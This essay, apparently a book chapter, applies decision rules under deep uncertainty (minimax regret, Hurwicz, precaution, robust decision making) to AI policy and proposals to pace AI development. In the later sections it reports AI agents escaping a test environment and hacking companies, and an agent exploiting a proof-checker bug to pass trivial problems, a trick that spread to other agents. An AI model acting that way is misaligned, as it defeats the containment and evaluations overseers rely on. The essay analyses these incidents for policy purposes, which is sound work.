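Manski and two co-authors applied minimax regret to climate policy, using six climate models and no probabilities. Dominitz and Manski later admitted, in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026), that nothing justifies assuming that one of the six models is correct.

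A weakness of minimax regret is that an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose a minister proposes a reckless race that would be worth −400 in the apocalyptic future, 300 in the utopian one and 10 in the sceptical one. The race has a largest regret of 390, so the government rejects it. But the best possible result in the utopian future is now 300, which raises the largest regret of safeguards to 220 and that of full speed to only 200. The government should now choose full speed, although it has learned nothing new about AI. Removing the race from the list would make full speed unacceptable again, which violates the condition that an acceptable option should stay acceptable when other options are removed. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024) describes this condition as perhaps the most central in the theory of choice.

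### Hurwicz's rule

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between the best and the worst case. The decision-maker picks an optimism weight a between 0 and 1 and scores each option as

a × best outcome + (1 − a) × worst outcome

For the three policies this gives:

- Full speed: 200a − 100
- Safeguards: 120a − 40
- Halt: 10a − 10

A halt has the highest score if a is below about 0.27, full speed if a is above 0.75, and safeguards in between. At a = 0 the rule is the same as maximin. (Some authors put the weight on the worst case instead, as *Critical analysis of classical scenario-based decision rules* does, and then 0.27 becomes 0.73.)

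The optimism weight reflects the decision-maker's temperament rather than a probability, and no evidence about AI could show what it should be. Two ministers who agree on every fact could therefore choose opposite policies because one is more optimistic.

*A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) also objects that Hurwicz's rule ignores everything between the best and worst cases. Suppose the government finds a second safeguard that is identical to the first except that it is worth 60 in the sceptical future instead of 5. The second safeguard is never worse and sometimes much better, but Hurwicz's rule gives both the same score because each has a best outcome of 80 and a worst of −40. Maximin has the same fault, but in practice a government can easily avoid it by discarding the inferior option before applying either rule.

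### How disputed numbers reverse the choice

If the government is willing to use probabilities, it can calculate expected values. The table does this for three sets of estimates.

| Apocalyptic, utopian, sceptical | Full speed | Safeguards | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30%, 60% | **26** | 23 | −4 |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 15 | **18.5** | −4.5 |
| 80%, 5%, 15% | −73.5 | −27.25 | **−8.75** |

The only difference between the first two rows is that ten percentage points move from the sceptical future to the apocalyptic one, which is enough to change the best policy from full speed to safeguards. If the utopian future stays at 30%, the best policy changes when the apocalyptic one reaches about 15%. Serious forecasters disagree by more than ten points, so each side can present a correct calculation that supports its own policy.

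The best policy depends on the payoffs as much as on the probabilities. With the estimates in the first row, full speed stops being the best policy if its apocalyptic payoff is worse than −130. Nobody can say whether the loss of civilisation should count as −100 or −130 on a scale where a utopia counts as 100.

If the utopian future has a 30% chance, safeguards have a higher expected value than a halt, however the other 70% is divided between the apocalyptic and sceptical futures. With these payoffs, someone who favours a halt on expected value has to be pessimistic about utopia as well as worried about catastrophe.

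### Sets of probabilities

A government that cannot decide between the first two rows does not have to pick one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains how to represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions, each of which fits what the person knows. When new evidence arrives, the person updates every function.

One way to choose with such a set is to find each policy's lowest expected value across the set, then pick the policy whose lowest value is highest. With the first two rows, the lowest values are 15 for full speed, 18.5 for safeguards and −4.5 for a halt, so the government requires safeguards. If it adds the third row, the lowest values become −73.5, −27.25 and −8.75, so it halts development. A single very pessimistic adviser can therefore determine the choice. If the set contains every possible probability function, this rule is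 the same as maximin.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare this rule with two less pessimistic ones in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. All three rule out an option if another has a higher expected value under every member of the set. With the first two rows, this eliminates the halt, because safeguards do better in both. One of the alternatives, E-admissibility, then permits any option that is best under at least one member of the set. Full speed and safeguards both qualify, so the government still has to choose between them on other grounds. If the evidence favours neither, this result reflects the evidence better than a single answer would, but it is less useful to a minister who has to make a decision.

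Evidence can settle which option to choose even when people still disagree about the probabilities. Suppose a safety test gives a bad result that was twice as likely in the apocalyptic future as in the other two. Someone who started at 10% for the apocalyptic future should move to about 18%, and someone who started at 20% should move to about 33%. Their estimates are now further apart, but safeguards are the better choice under both.

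### Which futures belong in the table

So far the government has considered only three futures. Betz has warned against judging a range of futures by its extremes, and leaving out a single future can change which policy is best under minimax regret. Suppose there is also a future in which the ruling party uses the safeguards to take control of AI and never gives up power. In that future, safeguards are worth −60, a halt is worth 0, and full speed is worth 40 because rival companies keep power divided. The largest regret of safeguards rises from 30 to 100, while that of full speed stays at 90. Full speed is now the best policy under minimax regret, although none of the original numbers has changed.

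Deciding which futures to include is therefore as important as choosing a rule, a point that *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* credits to the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. In a 2026 paper, Dominitz and Manski try to make this decision less abrupt. They give each future a degree of membership between 0 (impossible) and 1 (fully possible) and multiply its regrets by that number, whereas standard decision theory either includes a future or leaves it out. Unlike probabilities, the degrees don't have to add up to 1, so a planner can take one future less seriously without taking another more seriously.

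In the original table, safeguards remain the best choice over a wide range of these degrees of membership. A halt becomes best if the utopian future's membership falls below 0.3 while the other two stay at 1. Full speed becomes best if the apocalyptic future's membership falls below about 0.22. But nobody has explained how to tell a membership of 0.2 from one of 0.4. Dominitz and Manski leave it to later research to determine whether decision-makers consider the idea useful.

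They also allow for a future that nobody has thought of. The planner can't describe this future, but may be able to put limits on how good or bad each policy would be in it.

### The precautionary principle

In public policy, the best-known advice for acting when probabilities are unknown is the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This version does not itself require them to act. Stronger versions require precautions whenever an activity might cause serious harm, even if scientists have not established how.

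The principle began in environmental law and later spread to public health and dangerous technologies. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines how it applies under international law to the threat of human extinction from AI. According to Ethics Unwrapped, an educational site at the University of Texas, the European Union has applied it to AI through its AI Act.

A precautionary principle that requires maximin is too cautious for everyday life. The economist John Harsanyi objected that someone who always acted on the worst case could never cross a street, because a car might hit them. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only under three conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice: decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains above what maximin guarantees, and the other options could lead to outcomes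 they cannot accept. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic.

The condition that reliable probabilities are lacking holds fairly well for AI. Forecasters give probabilities for an AI takeover, but they disagree widely and have no record of predicting anything similar. Extinction is also clearly unacceptable. Whether an AI takeover is a realistic threat depends on how strict the standard is, which Gardiner left open.

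The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. In the table, a halt guarantees at least −10 and full speed might bring 100, so a government that follows maximin has to care relatively little about those 110 points. A healthy person in a rich country might agree, but someone with a fatal disease that AI could help to cure probably would not. The condition is easier to meet for a short pause, which postpones most of the benefits instead of giving them up. Gardiner's conditions therefore support a pause of a few years much better than a permanent ban. They also require the halt to be tolerable, and it may not be if a less careful country secretly continues.

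*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, denies that any single principle captures what people mean by precaution. It describes several precautionary practices from navigation and argues that nobody can rank them from weak to strong.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on the worst case. The first is that we cannot assign sharp probabilities and should therefore decide as if they were unfavourable. The second is that worse outcomes deserve extra weight in themselves. In AI policy, research could weaken the first reason for precaution by supplying the missing probabilities. A person who accepts the second might still want to halt AI development after researchers had measured the risk precisely.

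### When precaution forbids every option

A rule that forbids any action that might cause a catastrophe can also forbid the precaution against it. Building superintelligence might lead to extinction, but so might delaying it, if a pandemic arrives that only a superintelligence could have stopped. Good made this kind of argument for building an ultraintelligent machine early. Stewart uses the same dilemma as an example of deep uncertainty, asking whether slowing AI research would help prevent extinction or delay great improvements in millions of lives.

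The usual reply is to require some minimum of evidence before a threat counts, and to reject any precaution that is worse than the danger. This stops the precautionary principle from forbidding everything, but people then have to compare the evidence for the two dangers, even though the principle was supposed to let them act on a mere possibility. The evidence for one danger may be stronger. AI agents have already broken into a company's systems, whereas a future pandemic that only a superintelligence could stop is a special case of a danger that vaccines and quarantine can often reduce.

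The result also depends on how many decisions people judge at once. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, points out that each new AI system may add very little risk while bringing real benefits. Each release then passes the precautionary test on its own, and the principle may even require it, but the same releases may fail the test when people judge them together.

Suppose regulators forbid anything with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe, and that each release has a 0.1% chance. They approve a hundred releases in a row. The chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is

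1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

or more than nine times the limit. Vredenburgh expects politicians to judge releases singly, because they have been short-sighted about climate change. One answer is to set a limit for the whole series. To keep the total below 1%, each of the hundred releases could have a risk of at most about 0.01%. But this only works if the regulators know roughly how many releases there will be and can measure such small risks, which nobody can do for AI today.

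One of the philosopher Martin Peterson's attempts to state the precautionary principle exactly also has a logical problem. Under this version, we should reject an option if it is more likely than another to end in catastrophe, and if both are equally likely to, neither is better. Stewart proves that even a weaker form of this conflicts with the very plausible idea that making a bad result less likely and a good one more likely is an improvement.

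For example, two policies might each have a 10% chance of catastrophe. The first also has a 60% chance of prosperity and a 30% chance of stagnation, while the second has a 30% chance of prosperity and a 60% chance of stagnation. Almost everyone would prefer the first, but under Peterson's version of the principle the two are equally good. This result does not depend on precise probabilities, so supporters of the principle cannot avoid it by restricting precaution to cases of deep uncertainty.

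They could instead drop the part about ties and let other considerations decide between equally dangerous options, which removes this contradiction. But the remaining part still requires people to give up any benefit, however large, for even the smallest reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A sensible version of the principle therefore has to allow some trade-off between safety and benefits, as expected value does.

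### Pascal's mugging

Expected value also has a problem with extreme outcomes, because a large enough reward can outweigh a tiny probability of getting it. In a story that Yudkowsky invented and Nick Bostrom retold, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him an astronomically large reward. If the reward is a thousand trillion happy days of life, and Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in ten trillion, the expected gain is 100 happy days, which is worth more than a wallet. If Pascal lowers the probability, the mugger can promise a larger reward.

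The same trick works on the invented table. Suppose an enthusiast says that a halt might deprive humanity of a future worth a thousand trillion points, and asks the government to accept only a one-in-a-trillion chance that this is true. The expected loss is 1,000 points, more than ten times any expected value calculated so far. The policy now depends on the most extravagant story instead of the ordinary evidence about AI.

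There are serious arguments for accepting such results. Small probabilities often deserve attention, since a risk of one in two million to each of 300 million people means about 150 deaths. If a safety agency ignored every risk below one in a million, companies could cause many deaths by spreading the risk across enough people.

A second argument starts with someone who is certain to have one more happy year and is offered a 99% chance of a thousand happy years instead. That seems a good trade. Each later offer multiplies the prize by a thousand and the chance of winning by 0.99. If every trade is an improvement, the person should accept a thousand of them, which leaves about a one in 23,000 chance of getting anything at all. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to say which trade was a mistake.

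One way to refuse the mugger is to deny that value can grow without limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value among the four main challenges to expected utility theory. If no outcome can be more than a billion times as good as keeping the wallet, a chance of one in ten trillion is never worth taking. But near the limit, saving another million lives adds almost no value.

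Another answer is that larger promises should be harder to believe. The mugger can add zeros at will, so the size of the promise is no evidence that anyone can keep it. If Pascal's credence falls at least as fast as the promised reward rises, a bigger promise never makes the offer better. This seems right for made-up claims, and it doesn't require anyone to ignore small risks they can measure. An airline can use data from millions of flights to estimate how often an engine fails. Nobody has a comparable basis for putting the odds that the mugger will deliver at one in ten trillion rather than one in ten quadrillion, and that choice changes the expected gain a thousandfold.

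### Hansson's two tests

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, Hansson (2005) gives a way to examine what he calls mere possibility arguments without using numbers. In these arguments, someone concludes that we should not do A because it can lead to something bad, or that we should do A because it can lead to something good. His examples come from nanotechnology.

He does not think all these arguments are bad. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, points it at his own head and is about to pull the trigger for fun, someone should tell him that it could be loaded. The visitor should listen, even though there is no particular reason to think it is loaded, because pulling the trigger has no serious benefit to set against the danger. Research into tiny devices that carry drugs around the body is different because, although the devices might prove toxic after years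 of use, they might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do.

The test of alternative effects is whether the same action could just as plausibly lead to an opposite result that matters at least as much. Some critics opposed nanotechnology because armies might use insect-sized flying robots to attack. Hansson replies that the robots might also gather intelligence, and that reliable intelligence on both sides might prevent wars. If the two possibilities are equally plausible and important, they cancel out and the original argument fails. The opposite conclusion follows only if the opposite result matters more.

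The test of alternative causes is to check whether the result is just as likely without the action. For example, nanotechnology might widen the gap between rich and poor countries, but so might almost any useful technology. Nanotechnology might also provide cheap ways to remove salt from seawater, but until somebody outlines how, that possibility is a reason to support research in general rather than nanotechnology in particular.

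The tests give different results for different claims about AI. "Building superintelligence might lead to a war" does poorly on the test of alternative causes, because almost anything governments do might lead to one. The more specific claim that a country might attack its rival's data centres to avoid falling behind does better. "Superintelligence might cure ageing" is a weak reason to hurry if slower research with ordinary AI might find the same cure.

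An AI takeover passes the test of alternative causes because it cannot happen without advanced AI. It is harder to tell whether AI is as likely to save humanity as to destroy it. Someone who knows only that both outcomes are possible should let them cancel out. But anyone who has looked at the evidence on how well developers control their systems and how much AI helps medicine will probably find that one outcome has better support. *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* therefore treats arguments from bare possibility as weak and preliminary, to be replaced once people have considered the options more fully.

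Hansson designed the tests partly to correct people's tendency to consider only the possibilities that somebody has mentioned to them, or only those that support what they already think. In the nanotechnology debate, enthusiasts and critics each saw clearly how uncertain the other side's predictions were, but played down the uncertainty in their own.

### Why a credence of 10% is not Pascalian

Someone with a 10% credence in an AI catastrophe has reason to worry, just as they would about a pistol with a one-in-ten chance of being loaded. Critics sometimes dismiss concern about AI as a case of Pascal's mugging, but that would be fair only if the concern depended on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number of future lives.

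The argument also does not need astronomical stakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert estimate is a 10% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid. A tenth of today's population is about 830 million people, so a 10% chance of losing that many means 83 million expected deaths. Even at 1%, the figure would be 8.3 million. The estimate may well be wrong, but that is a question of evidence, and calling the worry Pascalian does not help to settle it.

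In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price offers a rule from ordinary safety work: the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. This is good advice for a risk of 10%, or even 0.1%. But without a lower limit on probability, the rule would have us give in to the mugger, who can always describe a failure bad enough to outweigh its improbability.

The size of the risk is also separate from how much one action reduces it. A treaty that lowered the chance of this catastrophe from 10% to 9% would prevent 8.3 million expected deaths, so a government can justify it without unusual reasoning. A small donation might lower the chance by only one in a trillion, which prevents less than a thousandth of an expected death. To argue that the donation does more good than buying bednets, its supporters may have to count trillions of people who might live in the distant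 future, and then they face Pascal's problem.

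## Planning for several futures at once

Maximin, minimax regret and expected value are all rules for choosing from a fixed list of policies. If every policy on the list does badly in some future, planners can try to design a better one. Robust decision making lets them do this without first agreeing on probabilities. They look for a robust policy, which does acceptably well across many possible futures even if it is the best in none.

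### How robust decision making works

Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed the method at RAND and described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). It grew out of arguments there about computer models that nobody could check. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged RAND's war modellers to predict how the conflict would go. The modellers declined, saying their simulations gave insight rather than predictions, and the sceptics asked what that insight was worth. One answer is that a model too crude to predict the future can still reveal a plan's weak points.

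Analysts usually predict the future first and then look for the policy that suits it best. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) describe robust decision making as running this analysis backwards:

1. The people involved agree on their goals, a proposed policy and a list of things they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run the policy through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time.
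3. They search the results for the combination of conditions that best separates the failures from the successes.
4. The planners amend the policy to cope with those conditions, compare the versions, and repeat the process until they accept the trade-offs.

Each run shows only what follows from a set of assumptions, so people can accept the result without believing the assumptions. This helped in 2007, when the US Congress was deciding whether to renew federal backing for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies had estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. RAND's analysts varied 17 uncertain factors and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much of the uninsured losses Congress would cover afterwards. The agencies had assumed that Congress would cover none, but at almost any other level of compensation, renewal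 saved money. The analysts could show how much the agencies' estimate depended on this doubtful assumption without predicting what Congress would do.

### A water plan in California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a fast-growing part of southern California. Its 2005 plan relied on pumping 75% more groundwater and recycling seven times as much water as before, but ignored climate change. RAND helped the agency test the plan in 200 simulated futures up to 2030, which differed in climate, the price of imported water and how well the agency carried out its own projects. The agency counted a future as a failure if the plan and any shortages together cost at least 20% more than expected.

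The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases. A search for a common cause found that the plan was in serious trouble only when three conditions occurred together: rainfall was at least 10% lower, at least 3% less water soaked into the aquifers, and cuts in imported water were larger than planners expected.

The analysts then tried versions in which the agency would compare projected supply with projected demand every five years and take further measures if the gap passed a preset size.

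| Plan | High-cost cases out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 2005 plan, fixed for 25 years | About 120 |
| Same first steps, with five-yearly reviews | About 30 |
| Reviews, more recycling and more storage for dry years | 25 |

The agency chose the last of these. Doing everything at once would have removed almost all the failures, but it was the hardest option to carry out. Nearly all the improvement came from the reviews, which cost little at the start. Lempert and colleagues add that the plan won support even from ratepayers who doubted climate change.

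The simulation is good evidence of where the old plan was weak, but weaker evidence that reviews would prevent 90 failures, because the simulated managers always held the review and acted on it.

### Signposts and triggers

The amended water plan is an adaptive plan. Such a plan sets out what to do now, what to watch (the signposts), the level at which to take a further step (the trigger), and what that step is. For example, an airport might design a new runway and reserve the land now, count its flights every month, and start building when traffic reaches 90% of capacity.

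A forecaster might say that traffic has a 40% chance of reaching that level by 2035. The airport can decide what it will do at 90% without this forecast, but the forecast would help it judge whether the land is worth reserving. Adaptive planning also differs from waiting, because an airport that simply waits may find that houses have been built on the runway site by the time traffic grows.

The Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people, is a much larger example. Scientists expect it to become drier but disagree about how likely each amount of drying is, so the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the river's main dams, used methods from this tradition in its January 2026 draft plan. According to the bureau's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), analysts examined how widely each option meets its goals and which river flows make it fail. For the final plan,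 they simulated each option under 400 sequences of flow, according to RiverWare (2026), whose software they used.

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) proposes a ten-year framework, with new operating rules about every two years. If forecasts put Lake Mead below 1,000 feet above sea level, or Lake Powell below 3,500, officials must consult about further action, which is a much weaker response than an automatic cut. The government chose short-lived rules partly because the seven states that share the Colorado River had failed to agree on long-term ones after four years of talks, so an adaptive plan can be a way to postpone a dispute as well as to learn.

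### RAND's advice on AI

Sarma and colleagues recommend similar planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They want governments to use forecasts to choose scenarios worth preparing for. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and they could prepare for early AGI the same way. Sarma and colleagues consider trends in computing power and investment fairly robust signals, but rate specific arrival dates low. A ministry should therefore ask whether it could cope with AGI in 2029 and with AGI in 2045, instead of planning for the median forecast.

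They also want the timing of each policy to depend on the evidence that matters for it.

| Policy | When to act |
|---|---|
| Security and safety | When tests show a dangerous ability, before the system is on sale |
| Research, training and infrastructure | Continuously, whatever the timeline |
| Help for workers | When job losses or lower wages appear, using programmes prepared in advance |

The first row makes sense because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists. The last row includes preparation because retraining schemes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up. The middle row is more doubtful. Sarma and colleagues take American leadership in AI as a goal and treat steady support for research as useful in every scenario. But if developers cannot control advanced AI, faster research brings the danger sooner, so this policy is not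 robust against an apocalyptic future.

Their triggers are meant to be concrete. Besides the automation of half of AI research, they suggest that planners rethink their longer timelines once AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own. People could still disagree about whether this trigger has been met. A believer could say AI met it by translating a 500,000-line program, which would take people many weeks. A sceptic could answer that translating a finished program is easier than designing a new one.

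A later chapter of the same study warns against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams and quickly mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, yet policy changed little each time. People find it hard to choose thresholds in advance, and then disagree about what passing them means. This caution fits poorly with the call for concrete triggers. One way to combine the two is to require a review by a fixed date once a threshold is passed, but leave the decision to the reviewers. They would need the authority to change policy, or passing the threshold would again have little effect.

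Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) wrote most of the first draft, and that human researchers directed, checked and revised it. They also say that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and all three models come from such organisations. This is a good reason for outsiders to check the text, though it does not show that the text is biased. Readers can still judge the recommendations by the arguments for them.

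### Three proposals to slow AI down

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its own agents were behind the Hugging Face break-in, and that they had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least one other company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause its model training, and that Altman then said the industry might have to pace AI development. A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

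Two more detailed proposals followed in November. Amodei outlined new legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which The Next Web described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The table sets out each proposal as an adaptive plan.

| | Action now | Trigger | Response |
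|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Develop tools for slowing down | None | Left open |
| Amodei | Compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies | A much stronger model is ready to help build the next one, or the government judges a training run too risky | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, or a ban on the run |
| Altman and Brockman | Companies agree on a first limit | A model reaches the limit | No further progress until the company shows adequate safeguards |

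Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, prints the open letter from frontier lab employees in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and praises it for asking only for preparation. People who disagree about whether AI needs slowing down can still agree to develop the means to slow it. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. However, it doesn't specify which signs to watch for or what would trigger a slowdown, so its supporters may disagree when someone proposes one.

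Nate Soares welcomes the letter's admission that society may need to buy time, but thinks its wording plays down the danger. He argues that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. This is a fair criticism of the letter's mild tone, but a weaker argument for one company or country to stop at once, because rivals could keep building elsewhere. That is why the letter asks for an international effort. Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that slows down alone falls behind and may not make anyone safer.

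Amodei's waiting period has an advantage over most triggers because it starts with something the company itself does, so nobody has to notice a distant change early enough. But METR's investigation of Anthropic took 77 days, so a similar one would fit into 90 days but not into 60. Somebody also has to define "much stronger". *AI leaders beg*, published by Axios in December, reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it regulates.

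Altman and Brockman's limits need a measure of ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts text, one word or part of a word (a token) at a time. If the model gave the N tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its perplexity is

(1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. Better predictions give a lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity.

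In December, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work with OpenAI. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Such training can make a model far better at mathematics without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company at the limit could keep using it to raise its models' abilities. This is a serious flaw because Christiano's main worry is training that rewards high scores instead of real help.

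There is also evidence that companies and AI systems exploit weak measures. Sarma and colleagues recall that the version of Llama 4 Maverick Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick quickly spread to other agents, although some tried to alert the organisers. A better limit would combine several tests, with outsiders keeping the questions secret and replacing them often.

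A plan to slow down also needs a rule for speeding up again. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to agree on a pacing framework at once, and to cooperate until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race for ability. There is no common scale for comparing the two, so believers and sceptics could disagree for years about whether safety had moved ahead.

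### When the trigger comes too late

A fast takeoff may be over before anyone responds to the trigger. In the earlier example, where each doubling of AI ability takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, the formula reaches infinity only 20 months after the fifth doubling. Officials who check once a year and need another year to act could take 24 months to respond, which is too late if the fifth doubling is the trigger. Using the third doubling instead would give them about 31 months, but an earlier trigger will also cause more false alarms.

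Measurement can be slow in practice too. The acceleration at Anthropic that METR reported in November 2026 had begun more than a year earlier. Sarma and colleagues accept that yearly assessments would be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s, and they want companies to track continuously how much of their research AI does. More frequent checks and a response officials have already rehearsed would help with a takeoff lasting years, but would do little about one lasting weeks, for which only precautions taken beforehand would be useful.

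### Who chooses the futures

Robust decision making is supposed to work without agreed probabilities, but analysts can introduce them without noticing when they choose which futures to simulate. Suppose a water plan fails in every dry future and in no wet one. It fails in 60% of simulations if analysts run 120 dry futures and 80 wet ones, but in only 20% if they run 40 dry and 160 wet. Anyone who picks the plan with the fewest failures is treating every simulated future as equally likely.

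The best reply is to report the conditions under which a plan fails instead of counting failures. "This plan fails in dry futures" is true in both samples, and people can then argue openly about how likely a dry future is. Lempert and colleagues do this when they ask what someone would have to believe to prefer one option to another.

This works less well for AI. Hydrologists have long records of river flow and understand how reservoirs fill and empty, but nobody has a comparable model of AI research. One modeller may assume that each doubling takes less time than the last and another that it takes more, and only the first modeller's simulation will produce an explosion. Simulations can help researchers decide what to measure by showing that a policy depends on this assumption, but they can't show that the simulated futures include the one that will happen.

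### What cannot be hedged, and what preparation costs

Some choices do not come in small steps. Once a company has published a powerful model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it cannot take back the copies. Planners can often postpone such a step, as Altman and Brockman's limits do by dividing one enormous decision into several smaller ones. But sometimes no available plan is robust. The Bureau of Reclamation admits that if the river becomes critically dry, even unprecedented cuts may not stop its reservoirs from falling. And if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a safeguard that begins after someone has built superintelligence is useless.

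Preparation also has downsides if the danger never comes. Sarma and colleagues mention rules that only large companies can afford to follow, obstacles to open-source software, and research that nobody starts. They add that people can defend almost any spending on safety by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

In the invented payoffs used earlier for AI policy, safeguards were worth −40 in the apocalyptic future and a halt −10, so a prepared halt that starts in time gains up to 30 points. Suppose preparing for the halt lowers the payoff by 1 point in every future. If the apocalyptic future has a 10% chance, preparation is worthwhile as long as the trigger works at least one time in three. If preparation lowers the payoff by 5 points, it is not worthwhile even with a perfect trigger, which gains only 3 points on average.

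False alarms can lower the average outcome more than preparation does. In the utopian future, safeguards were worth 80 points and a halt was worth 0. If that future has a 30% chance and the trigger wrongly causes a permanent halt in one such future out of twenty, the average loss is 1.2 points. Preparation takes away another 1 point. To make up for both losses, the trigger would have to work about 73% of the time in the apocalyptic future, instead of the 33% needed to make up for preparation alone. When the alarm is false, a pause of a few months loses far less than a permanent halt, so a government can use a less reliable trigger for a pause.
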